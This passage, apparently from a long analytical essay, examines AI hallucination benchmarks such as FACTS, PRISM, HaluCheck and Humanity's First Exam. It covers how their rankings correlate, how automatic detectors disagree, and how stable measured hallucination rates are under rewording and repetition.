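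This is consistent with Jung and Gonen's finding that models which more often decline questions about invented concepts also more often decline questions about rare real ones. Models can rank in roughly the same order by how often they decline each kind of question, even if all of them answer the questions about rare real concepts more readily.

Reasoning again had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

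### Do tests without search still matter?

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far switch search off. The objection to relying on them is that developers train their models to search and include search in their products, so many users never use the models without it. Search can also change which model looks better. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a lower average hallucination rate on HalluHard than Opus 4.5 (54% against 60%), but with search its rate was higher (38% against 30%). A buyer whose staff always have search on would have chosen the model with the higher rate for their use if they had relied on the results without search.

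HalluHard is good evidence that language models still hallucinated at the beginning of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom The Decoder cites, says that they no longer do. Results on short factual questions give his claim some support. GPT-5 Thinking with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the maximum for a test with about 3% faulty questions. The models in HalluHard all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

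Closed-book tests are also worth keeping. Models usually choose whether to search, and choosing well requires identifying which questions they can't answer correctly from memory. In Kale's test of questions about current office-holders, the models sometimes answered without searching, and all of those answers were wrong. Some people also use models without search. Fan and colleagues tested the open-weight models only without it, because those models' programming interfaces had no built-in search.

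A hallucination rate measured with search depends on both the model and its search tool, so it could fall if a developer improved only the search tool. Fan and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of the search comparison because their judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search service returned. A rate measured this way is right for someone buying the whole product, but someone studying whether models have a general tendency to hallucinate needs results with and without search.

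HalluHard and AA-Omniscience both tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku but ranked them in opposite orders. The HalluHard figures in the table are for replies without search, with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers / non-correct responses | 81% | 26% |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers / attempted questions | 56% | 58% |
| HalluHard, average rate | 65% | 80% |

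The short-answer percentages come from the launch results, and the figures per attempted question leave out partly correct answers. GPT-5 ran at a higher reasoning setting in those results than on HalluHard, but even with reasoning off, its hallucination rate on HalluHard is 72%, lower than Haiku's.

Haiku's advantage on the short questions came from declining them. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Declining lowers a model's rate much less on HalluHard, because the instructions for extracting claims exclude expressions of uncertainty, so an admission of ignorance isn't counted as a claim. It helps only if the model would otherwise have made a claim that was more likely than its others to be wrong. Fan and colleagues also found that models declined far more often on their own short questions than in long replies, so a model that is cautious on one kind of test may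 not be cautious on the other.

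## The FACTS suite and PRISM: do different kinds of error go together?

AA-Omniscience and HalluHard ranked GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku in opposite orders, but two models are too few to show whether models that make more of one kind of error usually make more of another. Answering that requires comparing the rankings of many models across several tests. Two sets of published results allow this comparison. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite covers 15 models on four tests, and PRISM covers 24 models on four kinds of failure.

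### Four tests and one average

Google DeepMind released FACTS in December 2025 together with Kaggle, a data-science platform that runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

- **Closed-book:** 2,104 short questions on things that users ask about and Wikipedia answers, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The team kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers.
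- **Search:** 1,884 questions that usually take several searches, such as the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Every model uses the same search engine.
- **Images:** 1,522 questions about pictures. A reply counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts, which people listed beforehand, and contradicts neither the listed facts, the picture nor common knowledge.
- **Grounding:** requests for a long reply that draws only on a supplied document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim. A reply too vague to help the user counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true.

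All four scores are accuracies, so a falsehood, an omission and a refusal lower them equally. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) defines the overall FACTS Score as their unweighted average. For Gemini 3 Pro it is (76.4 + 83.8 + 46.1 + 69.0)/4 = 68.8. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Closed-book | Search | Images | Grounding | FACTS Score |
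|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 46.1 (2) | 69.0 (4) | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) | 46.9 (1) | 74.2 (1) | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) | 44.1 (3) | 69.6 (3) | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) | 25.7 (14) | 54.7 (10) | 53.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 39.9 (8) | 36.2 (14) | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 39.2 (9) | 62.1 (5) | 51.3 |
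| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 (6) | 64.6 (12) | 40.1 (7) | 45.6 (12) | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 41.0 (6) | 69.9 (2) | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 (7) | 62.4 (14) | 41.8 (4) | 50.0 (11) | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 (11) | 74.5 (5) | 31.1 (12) | 61.8 (6) | 49.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2 (8) | 65.0 (11) | 33.1 (11) | 54.8 (9) | 46.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) | 41.5 (5) | 58.3 (7) | 45.9 |
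| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4 (13) | 66.3 (9) | 28.6 (13) | 56.1 (8) | 42.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 (12) | 66.2 (10) | 34.5 (10) | 29.3 (15) | 37.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 (15) | 67.3 (8) | 17.7 (15) | 43.1 (13) | 36.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro failed 55% fewer search questions and about 35% fewer closed-book questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its image score stayed level, but its grounding score fell by five points, which is more than the margin of error. The average alone, which rose from 62 to 69, would suggest that the newer model had also become better at sticking to a document.

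By March 2026 newer models had taken some of the top places, and no single model led in every category. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter on benchmark results, lists GPT-5.2 first on grounding (76.2%) and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro first on search (85.6%) and closed-book questions (78.9%). It also lists the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro first on images.

### Credit for declining

Like other accuracy scores, the FACTS Score rewards guessing on the closed-book and search questions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they publish each model's "hedging rate" (the share of questions it didn't attempt) and two other scores alongside accuracy. One is accuracy on attempted questions. The other, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. With c for the share of questions answered correctly and i for the share answered wrongly, it works out to

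F1 = 2c / (1 + c + i).

One more guess raises F1 only if its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. GPT-5's closed-book F1 is 59.7%, so a guess needs more than about a 30% chance of being right to raise it.

Some rankings depend on the choice of score. On closed-book questions, o3 has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 is ahead on F1 because it declined 13% of the questions and o3 only 2%. The most extreme case is GPT-5 mini, which declined 68%. It ranks fourteenth on accuracy but would rank seventh on the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which was about half.

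The image score also mixes falsehoods with omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest image accuracy because it covers many of the essential facts. If the score counted only contradictions, GPT-5 mini would come first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth.

### Comparing the ranks

If the four parts of FACTS measured one trait, they should put the models in roughly the same order. Cheng and colleagues don't publish correlations between the parts, but anyone can work them out from the table. Take each model's rank on two parts, let d be the difference, and add up the squares. For n models without ties, the rank correlation is

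ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

and for 15 models the denominator is 15 × 224 = 3,360.

For grounding and search, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 2nd and 15th (d² = 169), Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1st and 13th (144), and o3 is 14th and 4th (100). The other twelve models add 125, so Σd² = 538 and ρ = 1 − 3,228/3,360 = 0.04. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| | Closed-book | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
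| Search | 0.23 | | |
| Images | 0.54 | −0.10 | |
| Grounding | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

(Cheng and colleagues give two search scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74.5% in the main results and 69.8% in the detailed ones. Using the lower one changes no correlation by more than about 0.01.)

The average of the six correlations is about 0.25, which is low for four tests of one trait. But 15 models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the correlation of 0.04, and just above 0 to about 0.8 for each correlation of 0.54. With 15 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither 0.54 remains significant after correcting for having tested six pairs. The models also aren't independent, because they come from four companies and six are from OpenAI.

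The correlations also depend too heavily on individual models. Without the two Gemini 2.5 models, the correlation between grounding and search rises from 0.04 to 0.54. Those two models' search scores are suspect because the team removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This probably lowered Flash's score the most, and may have lowered the larger model's score too. Flash came last on search, and some of the apparent independence of the two skills may come from how the team picked the questions.

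### Models that decline in one test decline in the other

The term "hallucination rate" doesn't usually refer to accuracy. FACTS gives enough detail on two of its parts, closed-book and search, to calculate several of the rates from earlier sections. The next table shows how well the two parts' rankings agree on each rate.

| What the models are ranked by | Rank correlation, closed-book and search |
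|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.23 |
| Wrong answers / all questions | 0.32 |
| Wrong answers / attempted questions | −0.03 |
| Wrong answers / non-correct responses | 0.69 |
| Share of questions declined | 0.79 |

These results are some of the better evidence for a single underlying tendency. How often a model is wrong when it answers from memory does not predict how often it is wrong when it answers after a search. But a model that often declines closed-book questions also tends to decline search questions. The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses, which has non-correct responses as its denominator, therefore shows most of the same agreement between the two settings.

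The 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.45 to 0.93, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between it and the other correlations could be partly chance. Company habits explain some of the correlation, since all four Claude models are among the seven that decline to answer most often on each part. They don't seem to explain all of it, because the correlation among OpenAI's models alone is 0.77, though there are only six of them.

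The evidence is too limited to call this tendency general. Both parts consist of short factual questions with short answers, and Cheng and colleagues grade them in much the same way. Fan and colleagues found far fewer refusals in long replies, and Dong and colleagues found that readiness to act didn't carry over consistently between the tests they compared.

### Two ways to read an average

Whether low correlations are a problem for the FACTS Score depends on what the average is meant to represent. Measurement theorists distinguish two kinds of composite score.

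In a reflective measure, one underlying trait causes the scores on all the parts, so people who have more of the trait should score higher on every part. If the parts don't correlate, the measure has failed. The questionnaire for extraversion works like this, and so do the measures of ability that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes. Dropping one part makes a reflective measure a little less precise, but it still measures the same thing.

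In a formative index, by contrast, the parts make up the total. A cost-of-living index combines rent, food and fuel. Rent can rise while food gets cheaper without invalidating the index, but dropping rent would change what it measures. The weights do need justification, and statisticians base them on how much households spend on each item. The Apgar score for newborns, which Desai and colleagues use to defend mixed scores, is also formative.

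Most of what Cheng and colleagues write fits the formative reading. They call the four parts "facets of factuality", say that each requires different capabilities, and recommend looking at the parts separately for the fullest picture. They expect that a model may do well on one part and poorly on another, for example by summarising documents well but struggling to answer questions from memory. But they also present the average as a measure of "a model's overall factuality", which sounds more like a trait.

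If the FACTS score is a formative index, its weights need to be justified, and the only reason Cheng and colleagues give is convenience of comparison. Users' needs give no reason to weight picture questions exactly as much as search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores a quarter of a point higher than GPT-5, but raising the weight of search from 25% to 27%, and lowering the others equally, would put GPT-5 ahead.

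Differences in closed-book accuracy affect the FACTS Score much more than differences in search accuracy, even though the two have equal weight, because closed-book scores range over 61 points and search scores over only 24. The FACTS Score has a rank correlation of 0.92 with closed-book accuracy and only 0.37 with search accuracy. The search and grounding scores are more useful than the total to an office worker whose assistant always has search on.

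### PRISM: one failure at a time

FACTS separates tasks, but a single task can still fail for several reasons. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to build each set of questions so that it tests only one failure. The benchmark has 9,448 questions in 65 groups, which they sort into four dimensions:

- **Knowledge errors:** the model has learned something false or outdated.
- **Missing knowledge:** the model lacks the information. These questions concern invented things, private data or news from March to November 2025, along with specialist subjects such as medicine.
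- **Reasoning errors:** the model has the facts but combines them wrongly, for example in mathematics or code.
- **Instruction errors:** the reply breaks an explicit rule, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

Wu and colleagues convert every result to a score out of 100 and call the shortfall from 100 the hallucination rate. Their overall H-Score averages the four rates, again with equal weights. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest H-Score (13.9%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (14.3%).

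That is a very broad use of the word "hallucination". A reply with a forbidden comma may contain no false statement, and most of the researchers discussed so far wouldn't call it a hallucination. The dimensions are also less cleanly separated than intended. Wu and colleagues assign each question to a dimension in advance, but whether a fact is missing, wrong or present depends on the model. News from spring 2025 is missing knowledge for a model whose training data end in 2024 and ordinary knowledge for a newer one. About a quarter of the questions on knowledge errors come from TruthfulQA, which has the problems that Bang and colleagues found.

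Even so, the rankings of the 24 models agree better than those in FACTS:

| | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 0.46 | | |
| Reasoning errors | 0.68 | 0.48 | |
| Instruction errors | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All six correlations are positive, averaging 0.44. The three that involve instruction errors are too weak to be statistically significant with 24 models. The two kinds of knowledge failure correlate less with each other than knowledge errors do with reasoning errors. That is odd for a scheme that divides failures by their source, although a gap of that size could be chance.

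Differences in general ability could produce this pattern without any specific tendency to hallucinate. A large, recent model will usually beat a small, old one at almost everything, and the models here range from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which failed 54% of the reasoning questions, to Gemini 3 Pro, which failed 17%.

### When a remedy helps one dimension

Wu and colleagues conclude that the dimensions trade off against one another. They base this on a separate experiment with remedies, which used only Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations don't show a trade-off between models, which would make them negative. The table gives hallucination rates, with reasoning errors measured on mathematics.

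| Dimension | Base model, one example in the prompt | Three examples | Instruction-tuned version | Further training on maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge errors | 43.2% | 43.0% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Instruction errors | 35.3% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Reasoning errors (maths) | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

Training on worked mathematics problems reduced mathematical errors by 6 points and raised the other three error rates by 18 to 27 points. If one tendency caused the errors on all four dimensions, and the training had weakened it, the other rates should have fallen too.

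Narrow training may explain this result instead. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on one set of school mathematics problems, and training this narrow often makes a model worse at everything else. The experiment shows that this training was harmful overall, but a broader programme might have improved reasoning without the damage. The other remedies give little evidence of a trade-off. Instruction tuning lowered three rates and raised the fourth by 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues describe that increase as a loss in reasoning, but it is too small to mean much. Adding examples to the prompt lowered all four rates, by at most a quarter of a point each.

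The safest reading is that the same treatment affects the dimensions by very different amounts. Instruction tuning cut knowledge errors by 4.5 points but barely changed missing knowledge, so a developer who tracked only the H-Score would see an improvement without knowing which dimension it came from.

### Automatic detectors disagree

All these comparisons rely on the graders' verdicts without testing them. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests programs that decide whether a text contains a hallucination. It compares six types of detector on four datasets of dialogues and question answering, using output from 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The simplest type counts the words that the output shares with a reference text. A second compares meanings, a third generates questions and checks the answers against the source, and a fourth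 uses a classifier trained on examples. The last two are a GPT-4 judge (specifically the smaller GPT-4o mini) and a combination of several detectors.

Where labelled examples existed, Kulkarni and colleagues checked the detectors against them. On the scales they used, guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. The GPT-4 judge averaged 0.74, the combination 0.72, and a "consistency" evaluator 0.50. The classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the kind of dialogues it was built for, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of another collection, HaluEval.

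The detectors also mostly agreed only weakly with one another, and on one group of dialogues the consistency evaluator tended to contradict the GPT-4 judge. Some of the apparent agreement arose because detectors labelled nearly everything a hallucination. Two detectors that did this were both correct more than 80% of the time on two datasets, because most of the examples in those datasets were hallucinations.

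Instruments can agree poorly because they measure different things or because they measure one thing badly, and both happen here. An evaluator at chance level measures badly. But the detectors also gave different scores to Google's Gemma models, which often declined to answer. A detector that looks for similarity to the source scored them low, since a refusal doesn't resemble the source, while the classifier and the GPT-4 judge scored them high. Those detectors differ in whether they count an abstention as a failure, and better engineering wouldn't settle whether it is one.

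Most current benchmarks use a language model as the judge, the type that did best in this comparison but is still far from perfect. Cheng and colleagues chose judges for the FACTS grounding test using 320 replies that people had labelled, about four fifths of them as grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the people on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed slightly more often. They sensibly chose these two on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying grounded and ungrounded replies, but small differences between models on that test deserve little trust. The four highest grounding scores also all belong to Gemini models or GPT-5, the judges' own families. Cheng and colleagues used two judges to limit bias towards a judge's own family.

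### A property of the model or of the test?

In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detection from October 2026, Belikova and Rykov go further and treat hallucination as a property of "an evaluated configuration", which consists of the input, the output, the evidence available and the unit that the tester labels. That unit may be a whole reply, a claim or a few words. On this view, a detector's score describes the detector together with the benchmark. Scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if the benchmarks define errors in similar ways, label similar units, use similar metrics and draw on similar examples.

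They show how the choice of metric affects the score, using 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated words. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everything that at least one of the others had marked. A metric that requires identical boundaries gave an average of 0.07, while their own metric, which accepts any mark that lies inside a marked passage, gave the same marks 0.75. They acknowledge an obvious weakness in their metric, which gives a perfect score for marking a single character in each hallucinated passage.

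This is a strong argument against comparing raw scores from different tests, but it doesn't show that models lack a general tendency to hallucinate. A pupil's exam mark also depends on the questions and the examiner, yet teachers can still learn something about the pupil if the marks agree across many exams. Belikova and Rykov's definition applies to individual outputs, while a model's tendency would show up as a pattern over many configurations, like the shared readiness to decline in the FACTS data.

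### Producing errors and finding them

The strongest correlation in favor of a single property comes from Qiu, Liu and colleagues (November 2026). In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, they built a benchmark called HaluCheck by planting errors in true passages, such as a wrong date or a prize awarded to the wrong person. They asked 14 models to find, mark and correct the errors. They also had models write descriptions of people and things from Chinese Wikipedia, and measured how many of the claims were true.

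Models that wrote more accurate descriptions also marked planted errors in Chinese text more accurately. The rank correlation was 0.74, and the Pearson correlation was 0.83. Writing a description and proofreading one are quite different tasks, so this is real convergence. But with only 14 models, the rank correlation could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9.

The two tasks may have only knowledge in common, as Qiu and colleagues suspect. A model that knows when Einstein won the Nobel Prize can both write the correct year and notice a wrong one, whatever it does when it doesn't know. To find evidence of a tendency to hallucinate, a tester would have to compare equally knowledgeable models, or check whether models that guess more in their own writing also approve more false statements by others.

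Another part of HaluCheck relies less on knowledge. It contains records of AI agents at work, with planted errors such as a misread search result, and a model can find most of these by comparing the steps. In Chinese, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78% at judging whether a factual passage contained an error, the second-best result, but only 51% on the agent records, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models also scored close to 50% on the Chinese records, including several that clearly beat chance on facts. In English the gap was much smaller, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 82% on facts and 72% on the records.

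## Rewording and repetition: how stable the measured rate is

Comparing models across tests makes sense only if each test would rank the models in much the same order when repeated, which is part of what psychologists mean by reliability. Testers often check this by rerunning a benchmark and comparing the totals, but a model can get the same total with a different set of wrong answers.

### The same score from different errors

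Suppose a tester asks a model ten questions, each in two wordings, and the model always answers:

| Question | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Wording B | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Four of the ten answers changed between the two wordings, and only question 10 was wrong both times. The hallucination rate doesn't show these changes because it is 30% of all questions in both wordings.

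On a long test, the total score can be steady even if the model answers at random. A model that guesses randomly among four options on 1,000 questions will almost always score between 22% and 28%, although most of its answers will differ from one run to the next.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where several prompts give a model nearly the same accuracy but lead it to different answers on individual questions. They tested for it in 16 open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their main results come from TruthfulQA, Med-HALT (medical questions) and Wiki-FACTOR (true and false continuations of Wikipedia text). The other five are CommonsenseQA, FEVER, TrueFalse, HotpotQA and the English part of TriviaQA-Indic.

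They varied the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. For TruthfulQA, they put the six sample questions that precede each test question into 50 different orders. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options 20 times, and for Wiki-FACTOR, they used a program to write ten paraphrases. The table shows results for four of the models. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, and "changed" is the share of questions on which at least two prompts led to different answers.

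| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | Changed | Med-HALT accuracy | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 22% | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 61% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.2% ± 1.3 | 18% | 28.5% ± 0.6 | 56% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% ± 0.9 | 23% | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50% |

On Med-HALT, accuracy moved by about half a point while at least half of the answers changed for three of these four models. The exception, Llama3-8B-Instruct, has the same accuracy as Llama2-13B-Chat but changed its answers about half as often, and a hallucination rate would not distinguish the two models.

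The "changed" figure rises with the number of prompts, because a single deviation counts as a change. TruthfulQA had the most prompts of the three benchmarks but shows fewer changes than Med-HALT. However, shuffling the answer options may affect a model's answers more than shuffling sample questions does, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method.

### Random and consistent errors

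To sort the errors, Ganesh and colleagues calculate the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer to a question. If it is at least 0.8, they call the answer consistent. With 20 prompts, an 18-to-2 split between two answers just meets this threshold, and a 17-to-3 split falls below it.

Every question then counts as consistently right, consistently wrong or random. The random group includes questions the model got right with the standard prompt, because another prompt might have produced an error. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models were typically right on 25% to 30% of questions but consistently right on only 15% to 20%.

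Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, as expected from a test of popular misconceptions. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks when asked who was first to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Random answers were far more common on Med-HALT, often on questions whose correct answer was a number.

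Ganesh and colleagues argue that changing answers confuse people and erode their trust, whereas a consistent falsehood spreads misinformation. One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, while its instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking twice might help a doctor catch the first model's error, but not the second's.

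This split differs from Kim and colleagues' distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations, which depends on whether any rewording brings out the right answer. If a model gives ten different wrong dates for a battle, their rule classes the answers as confabulation and this one classes them as random.

The evidence comes only from multiple-choice tests of small models released between 2021 and 2024. Even among these models, the proportion of random errors on CommonsenseQA, FEVER and TrueFalse varied greatly from model to model, so we shouldn't expect it to be fixed for a given benchmark.

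### What detectors detect and what retrieval changes

Many methods for detecting hallucinations use a model's own uncertainty as a warning sign. Ganesh and colleagues tested four simple ones:

- the probability that the model gives to its chosen option
- the spread of probability over all the options
- the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer
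- the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct

For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over correct answers and over wrong ones, and tested whether the two averages differed reliably. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. Four detectors and three benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind. Scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 tests, but between correct and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, no detector separated correct answers from wrong ones.

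Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these methods detect consistency and not correctness. That is slightly too strong, since half of the tests for correctness succeeded, and a significance test shows only that a difference exists, not how useful it is. But the general direction of their conclusion makes sense, because a model that has learned a falsehood thoroughly need not show any uncertainty about it. This is also why Elbadry and colleagues found that uncertainty was a poor guide to outdated facts.

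Retrieval can correct a falsehood of this kind because it brings in outside information. Ganesh and colleagues gave the models a Wikipedia search on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER and reworded each question ten times. The models answered more questions consistently right, so the overall hallucination rate fell. Many of the remaining consistent errors became random because different wordings of the same question retrieved different documents.

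The search program ranks documents by matching words, so it was bound to be sensitive to paraphrase. A search by meaning might be steadier. Nobody checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Still, a developer who tracked only the total would see an improvement and miss the new instability.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

A score can also depend on which questions the test contains. Generalizability analysis, a method from educational testing, measures this by dividing the variation in scores into parts. When every model answers every question, one part comes from some models doing better overall (M) and another from some questions being harder for every model (Q). The remainder (R) is mostly interaction between model and question, as when a model fails a question that an equally good model answers well. If each model answers each question only once, R also includes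 chance differences between runs.

Two coefficients, each between 0 and 1, show how far scores from a test with n questions would carry over to another set of questions of the same kind:

G = M / (M + R/n)

Φ = M / (M + (Q + R)/n)

G applies to comparisons between models that all answered the same questions. It is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores on two such tests. It omits Q because a hard question is equally hard for all the models. Φ applies to the score itself, which would change if the new questions were easier or harder.

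Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, calculated both for 58 models that each completed the same 80 tasks. The tasks call for invention within limits, such as a story that must be consistent with a sheet of facts. A program scores every reply for imagination (new ideas that the prompt allows) and hallucination (content that the prompt doesn't support). In one story, a character recognises some coins by their weight as those used at a particular spice stall, which nothing on the fact sheet supports.

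| | Imagination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| M, differences between models | 0.41% | about 2.4% |
| Q, differences between questions | 74.5% | about 39% |
| R, the remainder | 25.1% | about 59% |
| G | 0.567 | 0.765 |
| Φ | 0.248 | 0.663 |

(The three hallucination percentages follow from the two published coefficients and the formulas above.)

The imagination scores are a poor basis for ranking these models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Tang and colleagues could distinguish the two models in only 54 of the 1,653 possible pairs, or 3.3%. When they ignored which score belonged to which task, they could not distinguish the models in any pair. They warn against drawing individual rankings from the results.

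The hallucination scores are considerably more reliable than the imagination scores, though a reliability of 0.765 is still modest. They were also more stable when Tang and colleagues changed the temperature setting. Across 43 models, the rankings at temperatures of 0.85 and 0 had a correlation of 0.88 for hallucination and 0.59 for imagination.

Overall differences between models and between tasks together explain less than half of the variation in hallucination. The rest could arise because each model reliably fails its own set of tasks, or it could be chance. Telling these explanations apart would take repeated answers from each model to the same task.

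The low coefficients partly reflect the length of the test, because R is divided by n. If the shares of variation stayed the same, a test with 3,000 questions would have a G of about 0.99 for hallucination and 0.98 for imagination. AA-Omniscience has that many questions, and its models differ widely in accuracy, which makes them easier to rank. The correlation between its public and private questions is 0.991, close to what the formula predicts for a test of that size. Its net score also barely changed over ten runs, but those runs repeated the same questions, so they can't show how a new set would rank the models. Low coefficients are a more serious problem for short tests, such as the 144 questions about changing facts that Hu and colleagues used.

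### Asking the same thing every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways.

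Despite the report's title, the main problems it found were recurring weaknesses rather than inconsistency. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user who asked again the next day might well get the same mistake. Many answers were reliable, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency only "in a handful of cases", including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer at all.

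The charity tested chatbots as the public uses them, which makes the results realistic for users. But companies could have updated a model or its search tool during the testing period, so a changed answer may reflect a changed product, and the results can't isolate the randomness of a fixed model. Twenty-two questions are also too few to support a precise rate.

### Right every time

Google DeepMind released a much stricter test on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.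 A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in repeated attempts.

| Measure | Top five of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Single attempts answered correctly | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success is enough | 100% |
| Families solved every time | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%. The top five models solved every family at least once, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of the skill. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

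Part of the gap follows from arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. A score for being right every time therefore means little unless the number of attempts is stated.

The choice of questions also widens the gap. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary easy questions.

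Visual mistakes, which have little to do with recalling facts, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of the wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Such answers contradict a supplied picture, so they would count as hallucinations under some definitions, but they are very different from an invented court case. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

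### Whether to publish two rates

The best reason to report random and consistent errors separately is that they need different remedies. Asking twice can catch a random error, but a consistent one requires better data or an outside source. A developer with separate rates could have predicted that asking twice would help Gemini 3 Pro much more than Claude Opus 4.5, as it did in the open-rubric experiment.

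The main objection is that the tester chooses the boundary between the two categories. When Ganesh and colleagues moved their threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9, questions moved from one category to the other, although their conclusions about detectors held. The type of rewording matters too. Two laboratories could therefore publish random-error rates that are no more comparable than hallucination rates with different denominators.

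A tester could avoid the threshold with a simpler figure by asking every question in two fixed wordings and reporting the share of wrong answers that recur unchanged. In the ten-question example, if the model gave the same wrong answer to question 10 both times, that share would be one in three. This takes one extra run instead of 49, though the result would still depend on the two wordings. With written answers, a grader would also have to decide whether two replies contain the same mistake. Ganesh and colleagues avoided this by using only multiple choice.

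The extra run seems worthwhile for any benchmark that people use to choose safeguards. If two models are both wrong on 30% of questions, but one repeats nine tenths of its mistakes when asked again and the other repeats only a third, asking twice is a useful check on the latter model but nearly useless for the former.

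## Item response and factor models: how many traits lie behind the answers

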